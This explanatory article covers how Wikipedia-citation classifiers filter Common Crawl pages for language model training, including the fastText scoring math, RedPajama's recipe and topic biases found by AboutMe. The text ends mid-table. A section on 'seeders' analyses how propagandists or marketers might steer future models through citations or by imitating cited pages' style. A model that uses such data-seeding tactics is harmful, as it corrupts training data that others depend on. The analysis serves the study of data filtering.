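# Wikipedia Citations as a Mark of Quality in Filtering Web Pages for Language Model Training

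## Quality filters and three ways a page can be tied to Wikipedia

Since 2023, some developers of language models have treated Wikipedia citations as a mark of quality when choosing web text for training. Meta started the practice with its LLaMA models. Its engineers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort items, to distinguish pages cited in Wikipedia articles from random web pages. They then discarded the pages it classed as random. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia and add a link, which raises the question of whether an outsider could influence the training of later models this way.

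A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, and later tune it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a foundation of the same name gathers with an automatic crawler. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

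### Why developers discard most crawled text

Raw crawl text contains menus, cookie notices, error messages, abuse and many copies of the same paragraphs. In the raw text of an earlier corpus, the Pile, the most frequent sequences of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) were character repetitions, including a string of dashes that occurred 11 million times. Training on such material uses computing time and teaches a model little.

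Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, report how much Common Crawl text they removed before filtering for quality while building an open English corpus. They began with 175.1 terabytes. Keeping only pages that a language detector scored as English removed 61.7% of the data, and deleting repeated paragraphs removed about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation. Together the two steps left 27.7 terabytes, a cut of 84.2%.

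A quality filter then determines which of the remaining pages enter the corpus. The simplest filters are hand-written rules, such as a minimum number of words or a maximum share of symbols. These rules run fast, but they count characters and words regardless of what a page is about. Other filters compare each page with text the builder already trusts. Albalak and colleagues describe all such methods as a function that scores each page and a mechanism that uses the score to keep or drop it. They consider it an open question whether comparing pages with trusted text is worthwhile, since the builders of several well-regarded corpora, including Dolma, relied on rules and the removal of duplicates.

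### From examples to a score

To build a classifier-based filter, the developer collects a positive set of pages that the classifier should score highly and a negative set, usually of random pages from the crawl. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building corpora, used 200,000 examples in each set. The developer doesn't have to define what makes the positive pages good. A common choice of classifier is fastText, which is fast and simple. It averages vectors that represent the words on a page and applies a linear decision rule to the result. Training adjusts the weights in the rule to separate the two sets as well as possible.

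The developer then runs the trained classifier over the whole crawl, and each page receives a score between 0 and 1. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what the score means. Write p₊(x) for the probability of a text x among the positive examples and p₋(x) for its probability among the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier gives

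s(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x)).

A page whose text is four times as probable in the positive set as in the random set scores 0.8, and a page equally probable in both scores 0.5. Finally, builders choose a threshold and discard pages that score below it. Some set the threshold directly, while others decide what share of the crawl to keep and set the threshold to match. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 loosened the cutoff with a random draw, so low-scoring pages still had some chance of being included.

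Because the score is based on a ratio, it depends on both the positive and negative examples. A text can be typical of the positive examples and still score poorly if random web pages resemble it too. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText filter with question-and-answer text as the positive set and ordinary web text as the negative set, then examined the pages with the most extreme scores. The web text contained plenty of well-formed news, and the paper suggests that the filter may have come to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. By contrast, a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites ranks news sites near the top.

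For this reason several researchers distrust the word "quality". Soldaini and colleagues call "quality filter" a poor description because it suggests that the filter measures how informative or complete a page is. Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether classifier scores measure quality. They reasoned that a model trained on the cleaner of two batches of text should do better even on dirty test text, since clean text is easier to learn from. This held when they corrupted text on purpose but not when they sorted pages by classifier score, so they concluded that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. Filtering by score did improve their models' results on benchmark questions, so the method has practical value even if "quality" is too strong a name for what it selects.

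### Resembling Wikipedia, being cited by it, and resembling what it cites

Suppose that a local historian describes a disused canal on a personal website, with an opening definition, dates in order and a neutral tone. No Wikipedia article links to the page, but it reads like one. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, introduced a widely used measure of this resemblance. CCNet is a chain of programs that takes Common Crawl text, removes repeated paragraphs and sorts the pages by language. At the end it applies a small language model trained on Wikipedia, which estimates the probability of each token from the four before it. From those probabilities it computes the perplexity of the text:

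PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₄, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step, and the lower the figure, the closer the text is to Wikipedia. CCNet divides the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity, called head, middle and tail. Wenzek and colleagues found journalism and other well-written text in the head. Some pages filled with lists of keywords had high perplexity, as one would hope, but so did chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Since some of that text might be useful, they removed nothing on the strength of the score. Later builders, including those of LLaMA, did use it to discard pages.

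A page is cited by Wikipedia if a Wikipedia article links to it as a source, regardless of how the page is written. For example, a console maker's announcement of a new machine may be pure advertising, yet a Wikipedia article may cite it for the release date. Anyone can check for the citation by searching a Wikipedia dump, a published copy of all Wikipedia pages at one point in time, for the announcement's address. If an editor later deletes the link, the announcement is no longer cited, even though its text hasn't changed.

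A page can resemble the pages Wikipedia cites even if Wikipedia does not cite it and it does not read like an encyclopedia entry. For example, a regional newspaper's report of a council vote on a bus depot might open with yesterday's meeting and quote two angry residents. An encyclopedia entry would not do this, but the report still resembles the many reports of this kind that Wikipedia articles cite. A reference classifier measures this resemblance. It is a quality filter trained to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from randomly sampled web pages.

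In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) give evidence that resembling Wikipedia differs in practice from resembling its sources. They rebuilt several published filters and ran them on one page from each of 10.3 million websites, which they had grouped into 50 topics based on how the sites described themselves. When only the top-scoring tenth of all pages was kept, their reference classifier retained 28% of the pages from news and media sites, more than from any other topic. A classifier of the same design trained on Wikipedia articles favoured university and research sites, retaining 26% of their pages, and news was not among the five topics it kept at the highest rates.

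Whether a page "reads like Wikipedia" depends on which filter scores it. Across the 50 topics, Lucy and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.382 between the scores of the classifier trained on Wikipedia articles and those of CCNet's perplexity model, which was also trained on Wikipedia. The perplexity scores correlated much more strongly with the scores of an English detector, at 0.860.

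### A cited table of figures

A government table is a harder case. Suppose a national statistics office publishes the population of every municipality on one page, as several hundred rows of names and numbers, and hundreds of Wikipedia articles on towns cite that page. The page is an excellent source for those numbers.

The page does not read like a Wikipedia article. A model trained mainly on sentences will give low probabilities to long runs of place names and figures, so the page's perplexity should be high, as it was for the keyword lists in CCNet. Its score from a reference classifier is harder to predict. The page has few of the ordinary words that distinguish a news report from a shop's website, but the place names might raise its score, and so might any similar tables in the positive set. Neither score takes into account how many Wikipedia articles cite the page.

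Many pipelines would reject the table before it reached a classifier. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, which Lucy and colleagues list in full, require more than 80% of the words on a page to contain a letter of the alphabet. They also require at least two different words from a list of eight that includes "the", "of" and "with". A page of bare figures can fail both tests. The filters for another corpus, RefinedWeb, deleted lines made up mainly of numerals, and dropped the whole page if those lines exceeded 5% of it. If a journalist rewrote the same figures as a 600-word story about shrinking towns, the story would easily pass these rules and might well score highly on a reference classifier, even without a citation.

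### What the citation does in a published pipeline

In documented pipelines, builders use Wikipedia citations only to train the quality classifier. They extract links from a Wikipedia dump, download some of the linked pages, and use them as positive examples. The trained classifier then scores each crawled page from its text alone. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) state that they "discarded pages not classified as references", so this filter depended on how the classifier labeled a page, not on whether Wikipedia cited it.

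The data that builders publish support the same conclusion. RedPajama-V2, a web corpus that Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe in *RedPajama*, comes with 46 quality measures so that users can design their own filters. These include perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia and the score from a reference classifier, but none records whether Wikipedia links to the page.

So a cited page does not automatically pass the filter, even if it is in the positive set. Nait Saada and colleagues scored their own positive examples and divided them into ten groups by score. As they made the filter stricter, models trained on the remaining web pages became steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The filter was selecting text that resembled only the part of the positive set least like ordinary web pages. Their positive sets were collections such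 as KnowledgePile rather than pages that Wikipedia cites, but the same ratio determines the scores from any classifier of this design. An uncited page can also score as highly as any cited one if it has the right wording.

A developer could check each page against a list of Wikipedia's links and admit every match. Some companies may do this privately, but Soldaini and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models disclose little or nothing about their training text, so the argument here concerns published designs.

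### Seeders and the question of influence

A seeder is someone who publishes web text to influence models later trained on it. A state propaganda network might do this, and researchers suspect that the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites does. A marketer might do it to get chatbots to mention a product. The commercial motive is open. Common Crawl told businesses in 2025 that a place in AI training data was becoming as important as search rankings once were, and in 2026 it published a free guide for marketers on staying visible in its crawl. Seeders may also have motives that many readers would share. Someone who fears that models will imitate the hostile machines of science fiction might publish stories about trustworthy AI, hoping to change how future models represent it.

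For all of them, getting a page into the crawl is not enough, because most crawled text never reaches a model. A reference classifier seems to offer a way around this problem. If a seeder gets one Wikipedia citation, the cited page may enter the positive set, which defines what the filter counts as high quality. The seeder's other pages, written in the same style, might then score higher too. This raises the question of whether one citation is enough for a seeder's style to define "high quality".

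The answer is yes only if several things happen in turn. Wikipedia's editors have to leave the link in place until someone takes the dump. The corpus builder has to pick that page from millions of linked pages, and that single example has to shift the classifier's weights noticeably. The shift then has to lift the seeder's other pages over a threshold they would otherwise have missed, and those pages have to change the model that trains on them. A seeder could also skip the citation and imitate the style of pages that Wikipedia already cites.

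## How the reference classifier is built and where it has been used

Meta has published one sentence about how it built the reference classifier for LLaMA, and the only technical detail in it is that the model was linear. Touvron and colleagues do not give the number of examples, the language editions of Wikipedia they used, the text features the model used, or the score a page needed to count as a reference.

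English Common Crawl pages that had passed the classifier made up 67% of LLaMA's training mixture. The remaining third, which did not go through the classifier, included computer code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and C4, an older cleaned version of Common Crawl that supplied 15% of the mixture. C4's builders had filtered mostly with simple rules, such as the presence of punctuation and the number of words and sentences. A page that failed the reference classifier could therefore still enter the training data through C4.

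Perone (2023), in *Large language model data pipelines and Common Crawl (WARC/WAT/WET)*, explained the LLaMA pipeline to other programmers and thought the reference classifier was a simple linear one, but could not tell which features it used. Perone also guessed that Meta had set its perplexity filter loosely to avoid losing useful text, and had added the classifier to deal with the poor pages that were left.

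### How RedPajama filled the gaps

The fullest public recipe for the classifier comes from RedPajama-V1, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data. Together AI released it with academic partners in April 2023. Weber and colleagues list the choices that Meta's description left open. For the Common Crawl part, they had to decide which crawls to use, how to build the classifier, and where to set the threshold.

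Meta had used five web crawls from 2017 to 2020 but didn't say which. Weber and colleagues took one crawl from each year from 2019 to 2023 and ran all five through CCNet. They dropped the pages that CCNet's perplexity model put in the tail group, so the reference classifier scored only the remaining pages.

For the positive set, they extracted 38 million web addresses from the most recent English Wikipedia dump available by 1 April 2023. They then downloaded 300,000 pages, fewer than one per hundred addresses.

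Next they cleaned the downloaded pages with CCNet, a step they call moderate cleaning. They do not explain why, but the likely reason is that the random pages had already been through CCNet, which strips out repeated menus and notices. If the positive pages had kept this text, the classifier could have used it to tell the two sets apart and learned little about the writing. *DataComp-LM* describes a similar problem with using Wikipedia articles as positive examples. At least one of the headings "See Also" and "References" occurs in 90% of articles, so *DataComp-LM* removed both to make the classifier rely on the core content of each page.

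Weber and colleagues then trained a fastText classifier on single words (unigrams). In an appendix, they report 300,000 training samples, but they do not specify whether this includes the random pages or how many random pages they used.

Finally, they scored the crawl and removed every document below 0.25, a threshold they chose to match the size of LLaMA's corpus. By Meta's figures, LLaMA's larger models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, of which 67% came from Common Crawl, and went through that part 1.10 times on average. That gives roughly 850 billion distinct Common Crawl tokens, close to the 878 billion in RedPajama-V1's Common Crawl part. The threshold therefore doesn't mark the point at which pages become good enough. If the five crawls had held twice as much text, the same procedure would have led to a higher threshold.

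Weber and colleagues thought their corpus probably still differed from Meta's, and they suspected that this partly explained why their larger model performed worse than LLaMA.

### What the published recipe leaves open

Wikipedia articles contain several kinds of outgoing link. A footnote may cite a newspaper report in support of a sentence, while a list at the end may link to the subject's official website. Weber and colleagues write that they extracted addresses from the dump, but they do not specify whether they took only those in footnotes or every address they found. If they took every address, the positive set could include a band's homepage that supports no statement in any article, and "pages cited by Wikipedia" would only loosely describe the classifier's positive examples.

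How the 300,000 pages were chosen from 38 million addresses is also unstated. A random draw would pick about a thousand times as many pages from a newspaper with 100,000 links as from a site with 100. A draw limited to a few pages per site would give small sites far more weight. Either method would presumably have missed pages that had disappeared from the web by 2023, since the builders downloaded the pages afresh.

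The sources also differ on whether the classifier works on documents or paragraphs. Weber and colleagues describe filtering documents, but according to the corpus's data card, Hugging Face's *RedPajama Data 1T*, the builders trained the classifier to sort paragraphs into Wikipedia references and random samples. The format of the published data suggests that they at least scored whole documents, since each record in the Common Crawl part holds one text, one predicted label and two probabilities, one for the label and one named for Wikipedia. Weber and colleagues also define the score as a prediction about the document in RedPajama-V2, a later corpus that reuses the same classifier. The builders may still have cut the training examples into paragraphs.

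When Together AI announced the corpus, it described the filter as selecting for "Wikipedia-like pages". That phrase fits CCNet's perplexity model better than it fits the reference classifier.

### The scoring formula

Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, introduced fastText as a quick alternative to neural networks for sorting text. The program looks up a vector for each word in a table, averages the vectors over the whole text, and multiplies the average by a matrix to get one number for each class. Call these numbers z₊ for references and z₋ for random pages. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, and the score is the probability of the reference class:

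s = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₊ − z₋))).

The second form shows that only the difference between the two numbers matters. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, used this fact to prove that the word vectors are more elaborate than the task requires. Averaging vectors and then multiplying by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector first and averaging afterwards. The program could therefore do the multiplication once for every word in the dictionary and store the results. With two classes, it needs to store just one number per word: the amount by which that word pushes z₊ above z₋. Write v(w) for this number, the weight of word w. The score of a page with N words is then

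s = σ( b + (1/N) · Σ v(wᵢ) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant b raises or lowers all scores together. Linear classifiers usually have such a constant, but fastText, as Joulin and colleagues describe it, does not, so b is zero for RedPajama's classifier. Meta did not name the software it used for LLaMA's classifier, so that model may have had a constant.

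A trained reference classifier of this kind is essentially a long list of words with a number beside each. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them, example by example, to raise the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The numbers tend to rise for words more common in the positive set and fall for words more common on random pages. The method is fast because it is simple, which is a good reason to use it when there are billions of pages to score. Joulin and colleagues trained fastText on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor.

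### What a threshold of 0.25 admits

Rearranging the formula with b at zero gives

ln( s / (1 − s) ) = (1/N) · Σ v(wᵢ).

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. A score of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero, and a score of 0.25 to ln(0.25/0.75) = −ln 3, or about −1.1. RedPajama therefore kept any page whose average word weight was above −1.1, including many pages whose words were, on balance, more typical of the random set.

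This example uses invented weights. Suppose a page consists of the sentence "The council said on Tuesday that the depot would close", and the classifier has learned these weights: "the" 0.1, "council" 1.6, "said" 1.9, "on" 0.2, "Tuesday" 1.5, "that" 0.3, "depot" 0.4, "would" 0.6 and "close" −0.2. Counting "the" twice, the weights of the ten words add up to 6.5, an average of 0.65. Suppose another page consists of "Add to cart for free shipping", with "add" at −2.4, "to" at 0, "cart" at −4.1, "for" at −0.1, "free" at −2.0 and "shipping" at −3.4. Those six weights add up to −12. The table gives the scores of the two texts, alone and together on one page.

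| Text on the page | Words | Sum of weights | Average weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentence | 10 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Shop line | 6 | −12.0 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| News sentence and shop line | 16 | −5.5 | −0.34 | 0.41 |
| News sentence and shop line repeated four times | 34 | −41.5 | −1.22 | 0.23 |

The page that combines the news sentence with one shop line passes at RedPajama's threshold of 0.25 but would fail at 0.5, which may have been LLaMA's. Lucy and colleagues list LLaMA's rule as binary, meaning that a page was either classed as a reference or discarded. A two-class model usually assigns the more probable class, which puts the threshold at 0.5. If Meta did this, its rule was nominally stricter than RedPajama's, though the two projects used different classifiers and crawls.

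Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt the filter with logistic regression, a linear method related to fastText. Their positive examples were up to 300 million tokens of pages that English Wikipedia references, and their negative examples were about as many tokens from a 2019 crawl. In their sample of websites, the bottom tenth of pages scored below 0.0025 and the top tenth started at only 0.383, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed more than nine pages in ten.

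The meaning of a score also depends on the ratio of random pages to references in the training data. With equal numbers of each, a score of 0.25 means that the text is three times as probable among random pages as among references. With two random pages for every reference, the classifier is biased towards "random" from the start, so the same score means that the text is only one and a half times as probable among random pages. Since Weber and colleagues do not give the number of random pages, the exact meaning of their threshold is uncertain.

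### What the score leaves out

Word order has no effect on the score, because addition gives the same total in any order. "The depot said on Tuesday that the council would close" is nonsense, but it contains the same ten words as the news sentence above and also scores 0.66. Joulin and colleagues partly solve this by treating short runs of neighbouring words as extra entries in the dictionary. Adding word pairs raised fastText's accuracy at recognising the sentiment of reviews and similar texts by one to four percentage points. RedPajama's classifier used only single words.

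The score doesn't depend on whether a page is true, either, because the formula doesn't compare the page with the facts or with other pages. If the council in the example had voted to keep the depot open, the report that it voted to close it would be false but would still score 0.66. Replacing "close" with "stay open" would correct the report and change the average only slightly. Changing one word can make a true statement false, but on a page of 500 words it raises the average by only 0.008 if the new word's weight is higher by 4.

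The score also leaves out authorship, because the formula has no term for the page's address, its owner, its age or the number of sites that link to it. A report on a national newspaper's website and an exact copy of its text on a site registered yesterday receive the same score. Names can still affect the score as words. If the positive set contains thousands of news agency reports, the agency's name may get a positive weight, which would slightly raise the score of any page containing the name, whoever wrote it.

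The average also ignores where words appear on the page and how many there are. Zolotov and Kung show that two texts with the same proportions of words always fall in the same class, so duplicating a page's text leaves its score unchanged. Dataset builders need other filters to catch repetition.

These limits apply to classifiers that work on single words. A builder could instead train a larger language model on the same cited and random pages. It would account for word order and might detect nonsense, but running it over a whole crawl would take far more computation. Its scores would still depend only on the text unless the builder also supplied information about the source.

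### Corpora and models that used it

The classifier that Together AI and its partners trained in 2023 has been in use longer than Meta's, which Meta never released. Its filtering first carried over into datasets derived from RedPajama-V1. SlimPajama is a cleaned and deduplicated version of that corpus, reduced from 3.0 terabytes to about 0.9. Zyda, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, refines several open datasets, including SlimPajama. The web pages that SlimPajama took from the Common Crawl part of RedPajama had all passed the classifier's threshold of 0.25.

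A model can be listed as trained on RedPajama data without having used any RedPajama text that the reference classifier filtered. Weber and colleagues list OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but its RedPajama data came through Dolma, whose builders took only the scientific papers and Stack Exchange discussions from RedPajama-V1. Neither part had gone through the classifier. Weber and colleagues also list Snowflake's Arctic, Apple's OpenELM and Salesforce's XGen, but do not say which parts of the RedPajama corpora each developer used.

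RedPajama-V2 made the classifier optional. Its builders removed almost nothing from the corpus and supplied the classifier's score as one of 46 quality measures. The corpus draws on 84 crawls from 2014 to 2023 and holds 113 billion documents in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Together AI published sample code that applies the old rule to the new corpus, keeping only documents with a classifier score above 0.25.

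The score exists only for the English documents. For the other four languages, the builders trained classifiers on Wikipedia articles instead of the pages those articles cite, so a French or German page is scored on its resemblance to Wikipedia itself. They do not give a reason, but repeating the English procedure would have meant extracting links and downloading a new set of pages for each language, while the text of Wikipedia is ready to use.

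The English score comes from the same trained model as in RedPajama-V1, whose weights reflect Wikipedia's links as of spring 2023. Links added since then could affect only a new classifier trained on a more recent dump.

Meta returned to the idea at least once. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, it reports experimenting with fast classifiers trained to recognise whether Wikipedia would reference a given text. It does not say whether it used such a classifier to filter the final corpus or, if it did, what threshold it set and how much text it removed. The published evidence therefore shows only that Meta tested the method, although Llama 3 is often cited as a second use of it.

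### What newer corpora use

FineWeb-Edu, from Hugging Face, is one of two 2024 projects that changed what builders of open corpora take as their standard. It uses an educational classifier. The developer asks a language model to grade a sample of web pages for educational value, trains a smaller classifier that needs less compute to predict those grades, and runs it over the crawl. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) summarises the result that drew attention to the method: a model trained on 38 billion tokens chosen this way performed about as well as models trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. When both had the same amount of text, the model trained on filtered text did much better.

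*DataComp-LM* kept fastText but replaced the positive examples. Its builders wanted instructions and answered questions on a wide range of subjects, so they combined OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with responses, and highly rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The scoring formula is the same, and only the weights differ. A page now scores well if its words are typical of a patient explanation, whereas the reference classifier favoured the vocabulary of news.

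*GneissWeb* (2025), a corpus from IBM, uses both approaches. One of its two fastText classifiers is the published one from *DataComp-LM*. IBM trained the other on a mix of machine-written text and pages that a language model had rated as highly educational, with 400,000 documents split equally between good and poor examples. IBM chose fastText because it needs little compute and because *DataComp-LM* had found that a fastText classifier with well-chosen examples could beat prompting a language model to judge whether each page is helpful, which takes more compute.

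Other research now uses these filters as reference points. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a study of which websites are worth crawling, scores pages with ten classifiers, six of them for quality. One of these is a fastText imitation of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which needs less compute than the original and is about as accurate. For a whole crawl, the study uses existing GneissWeb scores for every page that Common Crawl fetched. It defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which it treats as a stand-in for benchmark results. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) call classifier-based filtering a fundamental technique for building corpora, but find that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia can raise some of their scores above FineWeb-Edu's threshold.

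For someone hoping to gain influence through a Wikipedia citation, the change of examples matters more than any change in the software. A link on Wikipedia does not place a page in a collection of instructions or among the pages that a language model has graded as educational. Outsiders could still have some influence through the Reddit posts, because the public writes them and votes on them, but they would have to win over Reddit's users rather than Wikipedia's editors.

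Developers working in other languages have often gone back to using Wikipedia's own text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes how an Arabic model was built, reports on three fastText classifiers trained on different combinations of datasets, including Wikipedia articles. Two of them reached high accuracy on one test without correctly identifying any high-quality text. This can happen when nearly all the test items are poor, because a classifier that rejects everything will usually be right. The developers also ran a comparison on a balanced test of only 52 examples and tried an educational classifier. Their results suggest that positive examples taken from a convenient source may fail completely in a language where few people have tested them.

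The standard for each of these newer filters is a language model's grades, instruction and question-and-answer text, or Wikipedia's own articles. None is known to use the pages that Wikipedia cites, but that approach may still be in use. RedPajama-V2 remains available with its scores attached, so a developer can apply the 2023 classifier with a few lines of code, and the method is simple enough for a small team to repeat with a current Wikipedia dump.

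Closed laboratories do not disclose their filters, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company trains a new reference classifier for every model or dropped the idea years ago.

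## What the reference classifier counts as quality

A page can resemble the pages Wikipedia cites for several reasons. Its author may have written it with care. It may be about a subject Wikipedia covers heavily, such as elections or pop music. It may come from a profession or institution whose way of writing is common among cited sources. All three affect the words on a page, and the score depends only on those words. To tell these reasons apart, researchers need to know who produced each page, and Common Crawl doesn't record that.

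### How AboutMe linked pages to the people behind them

Lucy and colleagues took this information from the websites' descriptions of themselves. They found the 10.3 million sites by searching 24 crawls from 2020 to 2023 for English-language sites with a page such as "about me" or "about us". They used the descriptions only to establish what each site was about and who had made it. The filters scored a different page, chosen at random from each site.

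The researchers grouped the sites by topic and also divided them into 7.7 million organisations and 2.6 million individuals, using a program that counted pronouns and personal names. Among the individuals, a language model trained on hand-labelled sentences picked out the roles people gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". The researchers then used place names found by another program to assign a country to 6.5 million sites.

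They then ran ten filters on the random pages. Four detect whether a page is in English, one applies the Gopher rules, and one is CCNet's perplexity model. The other four are linear classifiers that share a design and negative examples but have different positive examples. The first classifier's positive examples are Wikipedia articles, the second's are pages that Wikipedia references, and the third's are pages linked on Reddit. The fourth's are a mix of Wikipedia articles, Reddit-linked pages and books, like those of OpenAI's filter for GPT-3. If two of these classifiers treat a topic differently, the positive examples are probably the reason.

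Lucy and colleagues call their rebuilt reference classifier WIKIREFS. Meta's own filter could score a given page quite differently. WIKIREFS's broad preferences are more likely to apply to Meta's filter too, because they come from the kind of page used as positive examples.

### High scores for news, low scores for blogs

Lucy and colleagues simulated two cutoffs for each filter. The strict one kept only the highest-scoring 10% of all pages, and the lenient one removed only the lowest-scoring 10%. If scores didn't depend on topic, the strict cutoff would keep 10% of the pages in every topic, and the lenient one would remove 10%.

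Under the strict cutoff, WIKIREFS kept the largest share of pages from news and media, at 28%. Clubs and associations, bands, and film production followed at 23% each, then research and universities at 22%. News sites made up 1.4% of the sample but 4.0% of what remained. Under the lenient cutoff, WIKIREFS removed 21% of the pages from personal blogs, a topic whose most typical words were "blog", "like" and "love". It removed 20% of pages from furniture and jewellery sites, 19% each from sites about homes and women's fashion sites, and 18% from cleaning and repair services.

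A low score for a shop could reflect poor text. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered shopping topics, they found product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. That explanation fits blogs less well. The Gopher rules, which catch very short, repetitive or garbled pages, removed only 19% of blog pages, compared with 26% of pages by individuals in general. fastText's English detector put 22% of blog pages in its top tenth, more than for any other topic.

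By those measures, most of the blogs are ordinary English prose. WIKIREFS still placed a larger share of blog pages in its bottom tenth than it did for any other topic, presumably because Wikipedia's editors seldom cite blogs. The classifier trained on Reddit links placed 18% of blog pages in its top tenth and 16% in its bottom tenth. These results are strong evidence that the reference classifier's score depends on the kind of writing as well as on whether the text is clean.

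Lucy and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others are held constant. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores vary. Pages from news sites scored 0.49 standard deviations above comparable pages from art galleries, the baseline topic, while pages from cleaning and repair services scored 0.55 below that baseline. Geography mattered far less, with a gap of about 0.05 between Europe and Asia. Each doubling of a page's length was associated with a rise of 0.11.

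Together, these characteristics explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest may come from differences between pages on the same kind of site. A random page from a newspaper's website might be a long report or a subscription form, and the researchers classified the site the same way in either case. Good writing might also raise a page's score above other pages on its topic. AboutMe can't be used to test this, because nobody rated how well the 10.3 million pages were written.

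### Occupation, prestige and organisations

The results for occupations are similar. Under the strict cutoff, WIKIREFS kept 32% of pages from the sites of people who called themselves correspondents, and about 30% for mayors, historians, bandleaders and sopranos. Under the lenient cutoff, it removed 25% of pages from quilters' sites, 24% from home inspectors', 21% from those of jewellery designers and people who described themselves as "mommy", and 19% from handymen's and knitters'.

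Many high-scoring roles belong to people likely to have Wikipedia articles, such as mayors and conductors, or to people who write the sources for those articles, such as correspondents and historians. A home inspector's account of damp in old houses may be accurate and clear, but Wikipedia editors would have little reason to cite it.

Lucy and colleagues compared all the pages for each role with those that used more of its characteristic words than average. Under most of the filters, high-scoring roles scored even higher on the pages with more of these words, while low-scoring roles, such as quilter, scored no higher or scored lower.

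The researchers compared each role's average score with survey ratings of occupational prestige, which were available for 462 roles. For WIKIREFS the correlation was 0.17, which is statistically significant but small, since prestige accounts for only about 3% of the variation in average scores between roles. The other three classifiers and the perplexity model had correlations of 0.22 to 0.23. Salary had no significant link with WIKIREFS scores.

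The prestige ratings come from the United States, and the comparison doesn't control for topic. Historians may score well because they write about history, not because people respect them. The evidence that an author's high status itself raises the score is therefore much weaker than the evidence that topic affects it.

Individuals had a higher average score than organisations under every filter that gives scores, including WIKIREFS. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for professional editing. One reason for the result is that businesses dominate the low-scoring topics, such as online shops. When the researchers compared the two groups within each topic, individuals scored significantly higher in only 32% of topics under WIKIREFS, compared with 60% to 94% under the eight other filters that give scores.

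The regression shows the same exception. With topic and length held constant, individuals' pages scored slightly lower under WIKIREFS and higher under every other filter. The WIKIREFS difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, so it would rarely decide whether a page passes. The lower score makes sense because editors often cite newspapers, public bodies and companies, and a classifier trained on such pages may pick up institutional vocabulary.

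### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found a clearer connection with social position in a different filter, one like GPT-3's. According to Lucy and colleagues, the study tested the filter on high school newspapers and found that it was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, better educated and urban areas. School newspapers make a useful test because they vary less in topic and genre than the web as a whole.

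The positive set, however, combined samples of similar size from Wikipedia articles, Books3 (a collection of books) and OpenWebText. OpenWebText imitates a corpus that OpenAI built from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points from users. A reference classifier's positive set instead consists of pages cited by Wikipedia.

The result may still apply in part. In AboutMe, the GPT-3-style classifier and WIKIREFS both gave high scores to news, film, music and research. Both sets of scores were also linked to prestige, though the link was weaker for WIKIREFS. The two classifiers treated individuals and organisations differently. Finding out whether a reference classifier would rank school newspapers by the wealth of their neighbourhoods would require running one on the same newspapers.

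### Whether the filter makes better models

A developer may not mind a filter that discards quilting blogs if the resulting model performs better. Weber and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the reference classifier improves performance. They trained models, each on 100 billion tokens from a differently filtered corpus, and averaged each model's scores over ten benchmarks. The models had 468 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

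Eight of the filtering recipes used the same nine crawls. The table below lists their average scores and their scores on three benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, PIQA tests practical reasoning about physical objects, and CoQA tests whether a model can answer conversational questions about a passage. The "mixed classifier" is a fastText model trained on Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit. The "importance weights" come from a related method that compares word frequencies in trusted and ordinary text.

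| Recipe on the nine crawls | Average | HellaSwag | PIQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 rules | 35.3 | 32.0 | 62.0 | 6.6 |
| C4 rules, all Gopher rules | 36.7 | 32.8 | 62.8 | 5.8 |
| C4 rules, Gopher repetition rules, importance weights | 35.9 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 6.0 |
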